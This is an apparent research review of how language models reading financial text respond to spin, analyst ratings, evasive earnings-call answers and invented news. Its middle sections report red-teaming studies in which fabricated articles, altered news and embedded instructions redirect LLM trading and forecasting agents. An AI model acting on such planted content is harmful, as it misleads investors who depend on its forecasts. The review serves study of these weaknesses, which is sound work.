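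But summaries don't generally favour the company. Lee and colleagues compared four summarising models and found that some tended to push verdicts up and others down. Any two of them led to different verdicts on about a quarter of the documents. This is the best available evidence on whether newer models still lean towards optimism, and it suggests that the direction depends on the model. It isn't conclusive, because the study compared summaries with full documents, not models with human experts.

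Losing context can also hurt a company. If a summary of the invented company's report keeps the 6% fall in revenue but drops the delays at two plants, it leaves out an explanation that makes the fall look temporary. The company benefits only when the headline is good and the missing context is bad. Lee and colleagues classified facts as headlines or context, not as flattering or unflattering, so their results don't show how often losing context helps or hurts a company.

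Management has some influence over what a summary keeps. In FutureSearch's *How to Summarize Earnings Releases with AI Without Missing What Matters*, an investor who compared summaries of S&P 500 earnings releases with high-quality forecasts reports that language models pick up details that seem interesting and miss boring ones that matter. Companies decide which parts of a release to make interesting, so they could use this to keep attention on good news. However, this is one practitioner's experience, and the comparison did not include rewritten releases.

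Summaries can also make a model's forecasts less accurate. Lee and colleagues tested summaries in a commercial product that predicts share returns, measuring how well its ranking of S&P 100 companies matched their returns in the following quarter. Their results imply that ordinary summaries weakened the match by about an eighth compared with full documents. The test covered disclosures from only three quarters, so the size of that loss is uncertain.

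## Do stated opinions, signs of authority and invented facts matter more than phrasing?

An investor's model may process analysts' reports, news articles and social-media posts alongside the company's own text. Those sources contain other people's opinions and sometimes false claims. A company that gains little by rephrasing a 6% fall in revenue might gain more if the model's input also includes a buy rating or news of a large contract. Several studies from 2026 measured how strongly models respond to such additions, and one also reworded an invented claim without changing its meaning.

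### Do models copy an analyst's rating?

*Fin-Bias* tests herding on analyst reports of about 4,000 word pieces each. The first sentence of every report states whether the analyst is bullish, neutral or bearish about the shares. The researchers gave 19 models each report as published, then with only that sentence removed or its rating changed. They then calculated

herding score = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[mᵢ = aᵢ]

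where mᵢ is the model's rating for report *i* and aᵢ is the analyst's rating, or the false one that replaced it. The term 1[mᵢ = aᵢ] is 1 when the two match and 0 when they don't, so the score is simply the share of matches.

| Model | Agreement with analyst, rating shown | Agreement with analyst, rating removed | Agreement with a false rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 87.4% | 33.5% |
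| GPT-4 | 95.9% | 89.5% | 48.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.6% | 79.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.3% | 84.4% | 36.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4% | 78.8% | 60.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 97.6% | 87.6% | 11.5% |

Showing the rating raised GPT-5's agreement with the analyst by about 7 percentage points. Based on the paper's figures for individual industries, the averages would be closer to 93% with the rating and 85% without it, a slightly larger gap. Agreement rose in all 19 models, so the increase is unlikely to be random variation.

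The high agreement without the rating is unsurprising because the rest of the report makes the analyst's case for that rating. Also, 72% of the ratings were bullish, so a program that always answered "bullish" would have agreed 72% of the time.

The false ratings are a harder test because the rest of the report supports a different rating. GPT-5 still gave the false rating a third of the time. Coincidence could account for at most about 13 percentage points of that, because GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst in about 13% of reports when the text contained no rating. The other 20 points or so come from one altered sentence in a long report.

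The false-rating scores in the paper's table average 38%, although its text gives an average of about 30%. Larger models were not reliably more independent. Gemma-7B, one of the smaller and older models, followed false ratings least but agreed with nearly all the genuine ones, which suggests that it followed ratings mostly when the rest of the report supported them.

### Is following a rating an error?

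A rating is also information, because the analyst may have talked to the company's customers or built a forecast that the report only partly describes. An investor who shifts their view towards the rating may be acting sensibly, though whether doing so makes money depends on how good the ratings are.

*Fin-Bias* allows a rough check because it measured the share's return over the 60 trading days after each report, adjusted for market movements. It labelled the best 30% of each year's outcomes bullish, the worst 30% bearish and the rest neutral.

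The analysts' ratings matched these labels about 33% of the time. Assigning the same mix of ratings at random would have done equally well, because 0.72 × 30% + 0.27 × 40% is also about 33%. Always answering "neutral" would have scored 40%. Over three months the ratings contained almost no information about returns, though they may be more useful over longer periods. Following them barely changed GPT-5's accuracy, which was 33.0% with the rating and 33.6% without it.

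Several smaller models lost accuracy without the rating. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, fell from 33.5% to 27.2%. But choosing the same label every time would have scored at least 30%, whichever label it was, so those models probably also had some other problem.

A rating also combines an opinion with a sign of who gave it. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) separated the two. They asked models yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and law, and gave them an excerpt containing the evidence. They then told each model that another assistant disagreed. In the best-controlled version of the test, the other assistant always made the same two-sentence argument, and only the description of the assistant changed, from anonymous to a specialist in the field.

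The specialist label made GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash go against their first answer 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points more often. In four newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, the combined effect was 2.0 points. The label therefore has a small effect beyond that of the argument, and this effect may be shrinking.

Tang and Lin also worked out when changing an answer pays. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *b* the share of wrong answers that the model changes, and *h* the share of right answers that it changes. Then

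change in accuracy = (1 − a)b − ah

Suppose the model first gets 90 of 100 questions right. If it then changes 20% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, it corrects 2 and spoils 9. Its accuracy falls by 7 points even though it changes wrong answers at twice the rate of right ones. To break even, it would have to change them at nine times the rate. In the main test, which covered five older models and 1,989 questions, disagreement from a supposed expert lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 16.1 points.

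Investment is different because nobody starts with 90% accuracy. If a model predicts the direction of a share price correctly half the time, the break-even ratio is one, and following even a worthless opinion doesn't reduce its accuracy on average. An investor who checks only average accuracy would see no problem. But whoever supplies the opinion decides which shares the model recommends, and analysts have their own reasons to be bullish, such as their firms' investment-banking business.

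### Invented news and embedded instructions

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested invented news on a simple trading agent. The agent gives GPT-4o-mini a stock's prices, technical indicators and news in a single call and asks whether to buy, sell or hold. Wang and Saxena added a short piece of text to the news and recorded whether the decision changed. The agent made about 10,000 decisions across 15 US stocks.

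Invented information changed 62% of decisions. Text containing new instructions for the model changed only 14%, or 16% after excluding a group of instructions that could not have worked on this agent. An embedded instruction conflicts with the agent's task, whereas an invented event looks like the information the agent is supposed to use.

| What the added text contained | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
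| One invented event | 79% |
| Invented technical indicators | 65% |
| One conclusion credited to several sources | 62% |
| A selective set of indicators | 53% |
| A claim that sentiment had shifted, with no facts | 51% |
| Instructions to the model | 14% |

The claim about sentiment is the closest thing in the table to pure tone, but its high figure of 51% may overstate the effect of tone. The study had no neutral control text, so some decisions may have changed just because the agent had more to process. Random variation wasn't the cause, because the decision never changed in 150 repeat runs with nothing added.

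In a second set of items, which imitated specific kinds of news, vague narratives changed only 26% of decisions, while invented regulatory or legal news changed 67%. When vague narratives did change a decision, they moved it in the intended direction 52% of the time, compared with 91% for invented regulatory news. Wang and Saxena describe the 52% figure as near chance. Vague narratives would therefore be of little use to a company, since they are about as likely to prompt a sale as a purchase.

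The main results come from a small model, and Wang and Saxena ran only limited checks on larger ones. They replayed five of the strongest items on five stocks:

| Model | All five items | Invented events only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 45% | 43% |

GPT-5 acted on an invented event much less often than GPT-4o did, but invented indicators changed 60% of GPT-5's decisions and none of GPT-4o's. With so few stocks, either difference could be partly due to chance. The study reports its check for random variation only for GPT-4o-mini, so such variation may account for some of GPT-5's 45%.

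In most of the study, the researchers marked the invented text as adversarial. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every marked item, but the same items changed 46% of its decisions when they appeared as ordinary headlines. The 62% may therefore be too low for an agent that processes an unmarked news feed.

People and older trading programs also react to false news. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. Hidden text, which a model processes but a human reader doesn't see, is a separate risk from persuasive phrasing.

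### The same claim with and without signs of credibility

The comparison between 62% and 14% shows little about wording, because the added texts had different contents. Another experiment by Wang and Saxena tests wording much more directly. They took five false news items, each about one stock, and changed one feature of the phrasing at a time. One item, about the arrest of a chief executive, initially changed the agent's decision in every run. It never did so after they removed either the named source or the words that made the news sound urgent, even though the alleged event stayed the same.

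This is the study's most relevant result for strategic wording, because the presentation changes while the event stays the same. It suggests that the agent reacted more to signs that the news was reliable and fresh than to the event itself. A company could add such signs to a true claim as easily as a fraudster could add them to a false one.

The drop from 100% to 0% also comes from only one item and one stock, with five runs per version. At the low temperature the study used, GPT-4o-mini gives nearly the same answer every time, so five runs provide little more evidence than one. The drop may reflect a change in a single borderline decision. The adversarial marker may also have made the agent suspicious, in which case the item's signs of credibility mattered more than they would for an ordinary headline.

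A named source is also more than a matter of phrasing. "Investigators said" adds the claim that investigators confirmed the event. Words that make news sound urgent often also indicate when it happened, which matters to a trader because the share price already reflects old news. By a strict standard, removing the source or the urgent wording changes the facts, and so does adding a hedge such as "unconfirmed". Such hedges cut the success rate by 60% to 80%, but a model should give an unconfirmed report less weight.

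Other studies disagree about how much the source matters. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, put invented articles into the news that a forecasting program searches, and labelled the same articles as coming from a major news agency, an obscure website or a frequently seen outlet. The articles moved the forecast probability by about 21 percentage points whichever label they carried.

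In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), by contrast, AI research agents adopted misleading claims more often when they came from high-authority sources (61% of the time) than from low-authority ones (46%). Format had a larger effect. The agents adopted claims presented as research papers 61% of the time and claims presented as social-media posts 37.5% of the time.

The different designs may explain much of the disagreement. Lu and Zhang's program summarises each article before it makes a forecast, and the summary may drop the publisher's name. Their articles were also 350 to 500 words long, which leaves room for other convincing details. Wang and Saxena's items were much shorter, so removing the source took away much of what made them believable. Lu and Zhang also forecast with small open models of seven or eight billion parameters, which may be less influenced by sources than larger models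 are.

If that explanation is right, signs of authority should matter most in short texts such as headlines and posts. In an earnings release, the company is the source, and the model has pages of other material. A company could still mention an auditor, a regulator or a well-known customer beside a claim it wants the model to accept. None of these studies tested whether such mentions work in a company's own report.

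### What one false article does to a forecast

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested whether five frontier models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.20, would doubt a dramatic story that appeared in only one place. The models forecast share prices and the outcomes of prediction-market questions about sports, politics and the economy, using five passages of news for each forecast. In the test condition, the first passage was an invented article that supported one side. For the stock questions, the article reported an event without giving any price or forecast, so the model had to work out what the event meant for the share price.

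| Measure | Stock questions | Prediction-market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that opposed the invented article and switched to its side | 82% | 74% |
| The same switch without the article | 17% | 5% |
| All decisions that changed with the invented article | 64% | 52% |
| All decisions that changed with a genuine article instead | 22% | 17% |

The 82% and 74% figures are averages over several models. On stocks, individual models ranged from 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 97% for Grok 4.20, so the newer and larger models were not clearly harder to sway. These effects are far bigger than most effects of rephrasing, which changed 32% of recommendations in the advice study, for example.

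The genuine article had about a third of the effect, which shows that the models weren't just reacting to a new document. It doesn't show that false news is more persuasive than true news, because Zhang and Stadie had each invented article written to bear directly on the question and push the forecast one way. The genuine article was just another piece of news from the same period. A true report of an equally dramatic event would presumably, and rightly, have moved the forecasts about as much.

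In their written reasoning, the models relied heavily on the false story. In the simplest forecasting system, the invented event was the main reason for 95% of the forecasts, and only 6% included any doubt that it had happened.

Zhang and Stadie then showed four of the models each passage separately and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the invented articles but also 46% of the genuine ones. Of the 975 passages, 195 were invented, so the models would flag about 191 invented passages and 356 genuine ones, and nearly two-thirds of their flags would be wrong. In a normal news feed, where false articles are much rarer, almost all flags would be wrong. Filtering out suspicious articles, one of the defences the study tested, therefore also removes real news.

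When told that exactly one of the five passages was invented, the models identified it 94% of the time. But an investor doesn't know in advance how many articles are false.

The false article also has to reach the model. When forecasting systems did their own searches on a set of stock questions, a simple system found the article in 17% of runs. Zhang and Stadie's reconstructions of two leading commercial systems search far more widely and found it in about 90% of runs. These reconstructions then switched 33% and 41% of the forecasts that had opposed the article. Both figures are well below 82%, and some forecasts would have switched without the article.

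An investor might not notice any of this from the system's record. On the stock questions, the forecasts were in the right direction 48% of the time without the invented articles and 52% with them. Accuracy rose from 46% to 86% when the article pointed the right way and fell from 50% to 15% when it pointed the wrong way. The article's author was guessing and was right about half the time, so the two effects cancelled out. Tang and Lin's formula also implies that when a model does little better than a coin toss, someone else can control its verdicts without making it less accurate on average.

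### Smaller changes to real news

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, tested a subtler method than inventing a whole event. A program makes small changes to real news and learns from the trading agent's reactions which changes work. Some edits alter only the tone, while others change a figure, a cause or the direction of a price movement. On average, the program had altered 69% of the news the agent retrieved, yet the agent's decision changed on only 26.67% of days.

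That is 16 days out of 60, all from Bitcoin trading in March and April 2023. The study doesn't report how often the agent changes its decision on identical news, so part of the 27% may be noise. The program could also tamper with the agent's own instructions, for example to make it overconfident, which no outside company could do. Without that tampering, the rate was 23%.

An extra step rewrote some altered stories in a more polished academic or journalistic style while keeping the altered claim. Without this step, the success rate fell from 26.67% (16 days) to 18.33% (11 days). The polished style may have made the altered stories more convincing, but a difference of five days is too small to tell. The study also can't isolate the effect of tone, because it combines the results for tone-only edits and changed facts.

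The altered news changed the agent's decisions but didn't clearly make them worse. The agent earned 22.3% with the altered news and 23.5% without it, and it earned 52.7% under one competing attack method. Bitcoin has no revenue or accounts, so the agent had less to check the news against than an investor in a company would.

Zhang and Stadie provide a cleaner comparison between small and large falsehoods. They changed one fact in each of 46 genuine articles. The altered articles reversed 32% of opposing forecasts, while invented articles reversed 74% in the same forecasting system. Up to 17% may reverse with no article at all, so the effect of one altered fact is modest. But the models flagged only 35% of the altered articles as fabricated, compared with nearly all of the invented ones.

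### What a model can check

A persuasive phrase such as "kept 94% of its revenue" describes a fact that the model can often find stated more plainly elsewhere in the report. If the phrase leads the model to give a better rating, that is an avoidable mistake, and a more capable model should make it less often.

No figure in the report contradicts a false claim about a new $200 million contract, and the accounts may not show the missing revenue for months. The model could ignore every claim it can't confirm, but then it would also ignore real contracts.

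GPT-4o's results in the trading study fit this distinction. It ignored invented indicators, which contradicted the real ones in the same input, but acted on invented events 93% of the time. But the distinction isn't fully reliable, because invented indicators often changed GPT-5's decisions even though it also had the real ones.

Inventing a contract is fraud, so most companies won't try it. They have more freedom with statements that nobody can yet prove or disprove, such as calling the plant delays "temporary", describing demand as strong or quoting an analyst's buy rating. A test of pure phrasing would exclude such statements, but no table in the report contradicts them, which is also what makes invented news so effective. Although these studies didn't test such statements in company reports, their results suggest that a company would gain more from them than from replacing "declined"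 with a milder word.

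## Can language models see through evasive or inflated wording?

A company can also talk at length without disclosing its bad news. An executive may dodge an analyst's question on an earnings call, or a filing may repeat old good news in fresh, confident prose. Counting positive and negative words from a dictionary handles both badly, because a dodge may contain no negative words and repeated good news adds positive ones. Language models handle both much better, which is the strongest evidence that they can resist strategic wording. But most of that evidence comes from models that researchers told to look for evasion, whereas an investor may ask only for a forecast.

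### Answers that don't answer the question

*EvasionBench* (Ma, Lin and Yang, 2026) had models sort 1,000 answers from earnings calls as direct, partly evasive or fully evasive. A person had already labelled the answers, with a third in each group. The last two columns show F1, a score out of 100 that falls with missed cases and false alarms.

| Model | Correct labels | F1, partly evasive | F1, fully evasive |
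|---|---|---|---|
| Eva-4B | 84.8% | 80.1 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.6% | 78.3 | 91.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.1% | 79.3 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.8% | 76.1 | 91.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66.7% | 64.3 | 75.0 |

A second person labelled 100 of the answers and agreed with the first on 89, so the best models are close to human performance. Ten of the 11 disagreements involved partly evasive answers, which most of the models also did worst on.

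Wording can still mislead Eva-4B, a small model that Ma and colleagues trained to detect evasive answers. About half of its 152 errors were direct answers that it labelled partly evasive, typically because the executive had hedged. One executive, asked whether something was still expected to happen, replied that the company expected it to happen soon. The human label was "direct", but Eva-4B treated "soon" as evasive. It made this kind of error on roughly 79 of the 333 direct answers, or nearly a quarter. Most answers on a real call are direct, so many of its flags would be false.

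The opposite error would help a company more. When an analyst asked for a number, some executives listed specific actions instead, and Eva-4B accepted the list as a direct answer. If an analyst asked the invented company how much revenue its plant delays had cost, an executive could sound concrete by describing a new supplier, an extra shift and a weekly review, without giving the figure. Larger models probably share some of these weaknesses, since five or six of the top models also mislabelled about a third of the answers that Eva-4B got wrong.

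Models also differ in strictness. On 3,645 answers on which two models had disagreed, Claude Opus 4.5 favoured "direct" 53% of the time, while GPT-5.2 favoured "partly evasive" 57% of the time. One investor's model could therefore miss an evasive answer that another's would flag.

### What non-responses tell investors

Earlier studies used models that are now outdated, but they also examined what happens after a company dodges a question. de Kok (2025), in *ChatGPT for Textual Analysis?*, reports that a GPT-based method detected non-answers with 96% accuracy and made 70% fewer errors than an older method based on fixed phrases.

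*How do managers' non-responses during earnings calls affect analyst forecasts* (Liang and Carrasco Kind, 2025) applied GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 to 107,564 exchanges between analysts and managers of S&P 500 companies, from 2019 to the third quarter of 2024. GPT-4 flagged a non-response in 14.5% of exchanges and Llama in 11.8%. Llama did not flag about 40% of the exchanges that GPT-4 flagged.

Their detector was noisy. When they ran each of 100 exchanges 100 times at temperature zero, GPT-4 repeated its original label only 76% of the time and Llama 69%. They had also adjusted the instructions until the model's answers overlapped by more than 70% with their own labels on 200 sections. Because they tuned and scored the instructions on those same sections, the overlap may be lower on new ones.

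Despite the noise, the flags were related to human analysts' later forecasts. In 4,284 calls with complete data, an extra 1.4 non-responses were associated with forecast errors about 11% larger and disagreement between analysts about 6% larger. Share prices were also more volatile over the following 60 days. The dodges may not have caused the errors, since a company in an unpredictable quarter may both dodge more questions and be harder to forecast.

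Liang and Carrasco Kind also had GPT-4 sort the non-responses into five types. Only direct refusals were clearly linked to all three of their measures of analysts' errors and uncertainty. Irrelevant rambling was at most weakly linked to them. This weakens the case that language models help here, because rambling is the type of non-response that a model should detect even though a list of phrases would probably miss it.

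### Flagging unusual calls

Lars Beckmann and colleagues at the University of Münster and Washington University in St. Louis gave GPT-4 Turbo a broader task, which Klement describes in *a simple yet powerful way to use*. The model first labelled each question-and-answer session "usual" or "unusual" and explained any "unusual" label. It then grouped its explanations into 25 categories, the two most common being long answers and detailed discussion of non-financial topics. Finally, it checked every session against all 25 categories.

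The sample covered S&P 500 calls from January 2015 to December 2023. According to the abstract quoted in *CEOs beware* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024), share prices reacted negatively to unusual communication and trading increased, and the reaction was stronger when the model flagged more categories. The team measured returns from the day before the call to the day after (LeCompte, *ChatGPT Interpretation of Firm Earnings Calls*).

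That window usually includes the earnings news itself. Poor results lead to harder questions and more awkward answers, but also push the share price down, so the price reaction can't confirm that the model's flags are right. In *Unusual Financial Communication*, a conference commentary on the study, Li (2024) points out that the model labelled calls unusual very often. Li also asks for tests on new data and suggests that some flags may reflect a manager's well-known personal style.

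One of Klement's examples suggests some flags were wrong. On a call about the acquisition of Esterline, one executive said expenses were higher than typical because the deal was large. Another said the fees were no different from what the company had expected. GPT-4 Turbo flagged these statements as conflicting, but both can be true, since a buyer expects a large deal to cost more.

### The gap between an executive and a chatbot

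A detector needs a definition of evasion. Bai, Boyson and colleagues (2024), in *Executives vs. Chatbots*, avoided this by asking how well a chatbot could guess the executive's answer. For each question on a call, they gave GPT-3.5 a summary of management's presentation, the earlier questions and summaries of the earlier answers. GPT-3.5 then answered the question as if it were a top executive, and the researchers calculated

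gap = 1 − similarity between the executive's answer and the chatbot's

The similarity again comes from comparing vectors. Suppose an analyst asks the invented company when its plant delays will end. A chatbot might reply that management is working hard to resolve them. If the executive says much the same, the similarity might be 0.9 and the gap 0.1. If the executive says that one plant restarted on Monday and the other needs a part that arrives in January, the similarity might be 0.6 and the gap 0.4. Stock phrases lead to a small gap, even when they sound confident, because a chatbot can produce them too.

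Across 104,932 calls from 2004 to 2020, the average gap was 0.31. Alpha Architect, an investment firm that summarised the findings, reports that calls with larger gaps had bigger share-price moves in either direction, heavier trading and lower trading costs. Analysts' later forecasts were also more accurate and closer together. Liang and Carrasco Kind found the reverse after non-responses, so the two studies support each other. According to the abstract of *Executives vs. Chatbots*, larger gaps also predicted more forecast revisions and more guidance from management.

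The gap can also be large because the chatbot's answer is bad. In one example from Bai and colleagues, an executive gave month-by-month freight figures, including a 7.3% rise in September compared with a long-term average of 2.8%. GPT-3.5's answer was that the IT group was very focused on the issue. The executive's answer was informative, but almost any relevant answer would have differed from GPT-3.5's.

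An executive who changes the subject could also produce a large gap, which the measure would count as new information. The link with better analyst forecasts suggests that most large gaps did not come from evasion. The gap measures only how much an answer differs from the expected one, not whether the news is good or bad. Larger gaps tended to accompany good news, probably because managers are more willing to give details about it.

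The results were similar with Google's Bard and an open model, but no published study appears to have repeated the comparison with a model from 2025 or 2026. A newer model's guesses would be more accurate, so its mistakes would account for less of the gap. A fair test would also need calls from after the model's training data ends.

### How a surprise measure discounts recycled phrasing

Costello, Levy and Nikolaev (2024), in *Uncovering Information*, developed a related measure for written filings. Instead of generating an answer to compare, they used a language model's estimate of how likely each word was. The surprise in a document D with words w₁ to wₙ is

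I(D) = −Σᵢ log₂ p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gave to each word after processing the words before it. (The real model works with word pieces, and the base of the logarithm only sets the unit, here bits.) A word that the model considered certain adds nothing. One with a probability of 1/2 adds 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/64 adds 6.

Suppose a model has learned from the invented company's past filings, most of which say that the board kept the dividend. A new sentence begins "The board", and the model processes the next three words. In each version below, it gives "the" a probability of almost 1 and "dividend" a probability of 1/2.

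| Next three words | Probability of the verb | Total surprise | Average per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept the dividend | 1/2 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 bits | 0.7 bits |
| suspended the dividend | 1/64 | 6 + 0 + 1 = 7 bits | 2.3 bits |
| preserved the dividend | 1/32 | 5 + 0 + 1 = 6 bits | 2.0 bits |

The measure works as intended in the first two rows, giving the familiar sentence little weight and the real news a lot. In the third row, "preserved" reports the same fact as "kept" but scores nearly as high for surprise as a suspended dividend, because the model has rarely seen the company use that verb. The measure therefore protects investors against recycled phrasing, but a company may still be able to make old facts look like news by rewording them.

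Costello and colleagues built the measure by training a small, 410-million-parameter model on company filings from 1996 to 2006. They then made a copy for each of 500 companies and trained it further on that company's own filings. From 2007 to 2023, each copy scored a new filing before being trained on it, so the scores never drew on later information. Training on each filing after scoring it also limits the trick with "preserved", because the word becomes less surprising to the copy. In an Apple filing from January 2007, the most surprising sentence mentioned the launch of the iPhone and Apple TV, even though the filing also announced record revenue.

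Swedroe (2026) gives results from the November 2025 version of the study. On the day of a filing, the size of the share-price move rose by 106% for the most surprising tenth of filings and by 24.2% for the least surprising tenth. When the team gave positive and negative words more weight the more unexpected they were, the difference in returns between the most positive and most negative filings grew from 53 to 422 basis points.

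These results suggest that investors react mainly to news, and that a model can separate much of the news from repetition. They don't show what happens when a company deliberately rewords an old fact, because Costello and colleagues scored filings as companies wrote them. The protection against repetition also comes from a purpose-built measure, so an investor who simply asks a chatbot to rate a filing doesn't get it.

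Summaries are a simpler way to remove padding. Kim and colleagues found that the tone of GPT-3.5's summaries explained share-price reactions better than the tone of the full documents, although they have since said they are re-evaluating their findings. The summary of a Disney call from November 2022 left out the chief executive's family visit to Disneyland and kept the losses in the direct-to-consumer business. But summaries can leave out caveats that a verdict depends on.

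### How much a transcript reveals

Language models often disagree when rating the same text for the same quality. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) compared seven models' scores of managers' answers on 1,946 calls from 2024. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.85 for sentiment but only 0.52 across all 13 measures, which included clarity and specificity.

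Specificity matters because a specific answer is harder to fake than a cheerful one. Boustanifar and Mansouri asked the models to count names, dates, amounts and other specific items, and divide by the number of words. The typical count ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's. Some models also badly miscounted the words, and the correlation for the resulting ratio was only 0.23. Using the true word counts raised it to 0.47.

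The models' clarity scores also correlated only weakly (0.13) with an older measure that counts evasive phrases. Either method could be wrong, and Boustanifar and Mansouri don't treat either as correct. The models' stated confidence didn't help identify reliable scores. Newer frontier models disagreed less, but a substantial gap remained.

Transcripts are also limited because they leave out the speaker's voice. *Lie to me* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) studied 1,039 calls, 212 of which came before a notice that the company would file a report late. Kimi K2.6, a recent language model, checked the answers for 45 features, such as whether the manager gave a number or refused to answer. A simple statistical model then used those features to predict late filings, and another model predicted them from audio.

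Accuracy here is the chance that a call followed by a late filing got a higher risk score than one that wasn't, with both calls chosen at random. Guessing would score 0.50. The text features scored 0.55 and the length of the call scored 0.71. The audio scored 0.90, or about 0.85 averaged over three training runs.

The text score may be low because evasive answers are a poor guide to late filings, not because Kimi failed to spot them. The audio score may partly reflect recording quality or the kind of company on the call, rather than evasive delivery. It was still 0.83 when the researchers shuffled short segments within each call, which destroys most of the timing between question and answer. If the score does reflect delivery, that is bad news for companies, because managers can rehearse wording more easily than their tone of voice under questioning.

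### Detecting spin is different from resisting it

A model that flags an evasive answer on request may still give the company a better forecast because of that answer. The studies test different parts of this problem:

| Studies | What the language model did | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, de Kok, Liang and Carrasco Kind, the Münster and Washington University team | Labelled evasive or unusual answers when asked | Detection |
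| Chen and Zhang | Labelled features of answers, which a separate model used to predict late filings | Detection, and whether it helps another model's forecast |
| Bai and colleagues, Costello and colleagues | Answered questions or assigned probabilities to words | How much new information a text contains |
| Khaybullina | Predicted share-price reactions to invented announcements | The forecast |
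| Matera | Rewrote calls, while a separate model predicted forecasts | The forecast of a simulated human analyst |

Li, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, had GPT forecast earnings after real earnings releases. GPT focused on consistent parts of the narrative, similar to those human analysts focus on, but this focus didn't always go with more accurate forecasts. The researchers studied the releases as companies wrote them, so the result doesn't show whether more flattering wording would have changed the forecasts.

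None of these studies tests whether a model both detects strategic wording and resists it in a forecast. The closest evidence concerns other kinds of influence. The models Zhang and Stadie tested usually flagged invented articles when asked, but rarely questioned them when forecasting. In Khaybullina's study, Phi-3.5-mini usually identified earnings results correctly but gave more weight to an irrelevant comment. Both results suggest that a model's success at detection is weak evidence that its forecasts are sound.

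A simple, direct test for inflated wording would use a plain and a flattering version of the same passage, with identical facts. In some conversations, a researcher would ask the model whether the passage was inflated, and in others, the researcher would ask for a forecast without mentioning spin. If the model flagged the flattering version but also gave it the higher forecast, the spin would have affected its forecast even though it could detect it.

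Testing for evasion requires a different comparison, because an evasive answer leaves out a fact that a direct answer contains. The researcher could compare a long, friendly evasive answer with an open refusal to give the same figure. Both withhold the same information, so a better forecast for the company after the evasive answer would be due to its wording.

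## Do companies write differently when language models are reading?

A company can deliberately exploit a model's weaknesses only if it writes with the model in mind. Good evidence shows that companies adjusted their wording to dictionary counts. The evidence is weaker for BERT, and for chatbots such as ChatGPT it consists mostly of small studies and anecdotes.

### Before and after the 2011 word list

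The main evidence comes from *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*. Cao and colleagues compared companies whose filings attract many automated downloads with companies whose filings attract few, before and after Loughran and McDonald published their word list in 2011. If companies were writing for software that counts words on the list, those with more automated downloads should have cut more of these words after 2011.

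The SEC's server logs record which internet address requested each filing. Cao and colleagues treated an address as a machine on any day when it downloaded filings from more than 50 companies. They estimated a company's machine readership from the automated downloads of its filings over the previous four quarters. The heaviest downloaders among investors were Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma, hedge funds that trade using computer models, so many of the downloads probably fed trading software.

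Negative words also become rarer when business improves. As a control, Cao and colleagues counted negative words from the older Harvard dictionary too. Better business should lower both counts, whereas an attempt to please software that uses the new list should lower only the new count. In simplified form, they fitted

negative share = β × (machine downloads × after 2011) + γ × machine downloads + company traits + company average + year average

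where machine downloads are on a logarithmic scale, and "after 2011" is 1 for filings from 2012 onwards and 0 for filings up to 2010. A negative β means that high machine readership went with a larger drop in negative words after the list came out. The data covered about 158,500 10-Ks and 10-Qs from 2004 to 2016, leaving out 2011.

The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in machine downloads, in percentage points of all words in a filing, calculated from the results in their June 2022 draft. The middle column adjusts for differences between industries, and the last column adjusts for each company's usual style.

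| Negative words counted | Allowing for industry | Allowing for company |
|---|---|---|
| Loughran-McDonald list | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Harvard list | +0.02 (not distinguishable from zero) | +0.05 |

The average filing had 1.63 Loughran-McDonald words per 100, so the drop is about 5% to 7%. A 10,000-word text would have 9 to 11 fewer of these words, out of about 163.

Even this probably overstates the difference between two similar companies. One standard deviation is nearly a sixfold difference in downloads, but most of the variation arises because downloads grew over time. The year and a few company traits explain about 92% of the variation. Similar companies in the same year typically differ much less in downloads, which implies an effect of only two or three words in 10,000.

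"Declined" was among the words that companies cut most. Its frequency fell by about a fifth, according to slides that Cao and colleagues presented in September 2022. The slight rise in Harvard words suggests that some companies switched to synonyms missing from the new list, as in the earlier example of "declined" and "decreased". (The draft describes the substitution the other way round, but its own table contradicts that.)

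Companies with many automated readers also cut words that Loughran and McDonald list as litigious, uncertain, weak or strong, such as "possibly" and "must". Some of these cuts may have changed the meaning, since deleting "possibly" from a forecast makes the claim firmer.

### Other explanations for the drop

A weakness of the Harvard control is that most of the Harvard count comes from words like "tax" and "cost", which companies keep using when business improves. If companies with many automated readers recovered faster from the 2008 financial crisis, their Loughran-McDonald count would have fallen while their Harvard count hardly moved, which is close to what the table shows.

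Cao and colleagues reduced this worry but couldn't remove it. They controlled for profitability, sales growth and share returns, and adding controls for misstatements, bankruptcies and forced departures of chief executives barely changed the result. The filings with the most and the fewest automated downloads also followed similar trends until 2011 and diverged only afterwards, so a faster recovery could explain the gap only if it began around that time.

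Companies may also have learned from the list which words bother human readers. A communications department could avoid "misstatement" because of journalists, whatever software investors use. The main test controlled for ordinary downloads in general, but it didn't measure whether they too became linked to fewer listed words after 2011, which would have been a useful comparison. The 2011 cutoff is also imprecise, because Loughran and McDonald had circulated their paper since 2009.

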